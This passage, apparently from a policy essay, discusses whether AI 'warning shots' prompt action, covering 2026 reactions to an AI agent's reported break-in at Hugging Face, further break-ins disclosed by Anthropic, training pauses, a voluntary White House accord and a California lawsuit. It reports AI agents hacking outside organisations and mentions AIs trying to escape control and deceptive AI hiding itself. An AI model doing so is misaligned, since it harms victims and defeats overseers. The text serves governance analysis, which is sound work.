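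One participant in these debates guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have had an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance of making it a lot better. He called these probabilities very unreliable, but they are useful because they account for the harm that panic could do.

### Whether governments need a disaster at all

According to a 2026 argument, governments could act on AI before anyone dies, contrary to an assumption behind much of this debate. In the past, politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives weren't at stake. A single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them, so politicians who understood this should treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. Governments recognised the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. Job losses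 and public appeals such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter could also create support for limits on AI.

The nuclear example only partly supports this conclusion. Governments understood the danger early, and they responded by racing to build the weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on the details. Leaders may likewise see the danger of AI clearly but decide that letting a rival develop it first would be more dangerous.

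A commenter made a different objection, that most people's beliefs about such dangers are emotional and abstract predictions rarely change them. He thought a warning had to be vivid but didn't have to be real, and suggested detailed fictional scenarios, films or even a video game.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

In September, public concern about AI rose sharply. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 110 million times. Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

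Many of these people had been saying similar things for years. Axios traces the sudden attention to the resignation rather than to any act by an AI, which supports the view that people can become alarmed without a disaster. The July attack may have made them more willing to listen, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the post or of existing anger about jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

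Six years before his part in this, Hubinger had predicted that a deceptive AI was unlikely to reveal itself. The public finally took notice because people described the danger.

The companies' clearest response was to stop some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September the Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause costs a company money and delays its work, so it is better evidence of concern than a public statement, but the company still decides when to resume.

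The US government's response was weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. At about the same time, the Associated Press reported that Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and, according to Axios, called senators to a briefing on the dangers.

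California went further in November and sued OpenAI. This could be the most consequential official response to the attack, because a lawsuit can force a company to disclose records and may lead to penalties. But the suit concerns what OpenAI has already done and failed to report, while the people who want limits on superintelligence are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

Some advocates of a halt to AI development proposed a list of conditions in 2026 that a warning shot has to meet before it leads to effective action. The July attack meets some of them much better than others:

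| Condition | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| It comes early enough for people to react | Yes, as far as anyone can tell |
| People feel its effects | Barely, since it did customers little harm |
| It is sudden | Partly, because the attack took days but the details emerged over months |
| It surprises people | Partly, because experts had warned about AI hacking for years |
| People blame AI for it | Yes, because OpenAI confirmed its role |
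| It turns people against further AI development | Partly, though it also strengthens the case for better AI defences |
| A suitable policy is ready, with people to argue for it | Partly, because proposals existed but the White House chose a voluntary accord |

The attack's biggest weakness as a warning was probably that few people felt its effects. Earlier cyberattacks show how much this matters. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but this made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals carried out a technically less impressive attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down and paid the attackers $4.4 million. Millions of people noticed the attack as drivers queued for petrol and prices rose, and the White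 House got involved.

A series of attacks like the one on Hugging Face may therefore worry specialists more and more while everyone else gets used to them. Yudkowsky and Soares expected something like this, writing that when AI tries a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and when it tries more competently, it will be an old story. The reaction in 2026 was stronger than they predicted, since one company paused its training and a state went to court. But the attack was still new then, and it isn't yet clear whether later ones will get as much attention.

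### Deciding in advance what counts

People could reduce Gwern's problem by agreeing beforehand which events would require action. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* recommends negotiating such agreements, in which everyone accepts that a specified event would be a tipping point. Companies and governments would then find it harder to explain an incident away, because they would already have said what it meant.

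An agreement could, for example, require a developer whose AI agent breaks into an outside organisation to stop training models of that kind until independent investigators have identified the cause. This rule would have triggered a pause as soon as OpenAI discovered its role in the July attack. It would also have applied to the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed at the end of that month, though they attracted less attention.

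An agreement that made developers pause after every break-in would give them a reason not to look for break-ins, so it would also have to reward disclosure or give outside investigators access to the records. A threshold for pausing that is too low would stop work over trivial accidents, and people would soon ask for exceptions. If the threshold required many deaths, the first event to reach it might come when catastrophe could no longer be prevented.

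Gradual harm may never produce an incident, so it needs a different kind of trigger for action. The utility's managers could agree to rebuild their planning team if the staff ever failed a yearly trial without the AI. They would have to decide this while they still had planners who could train new ones.
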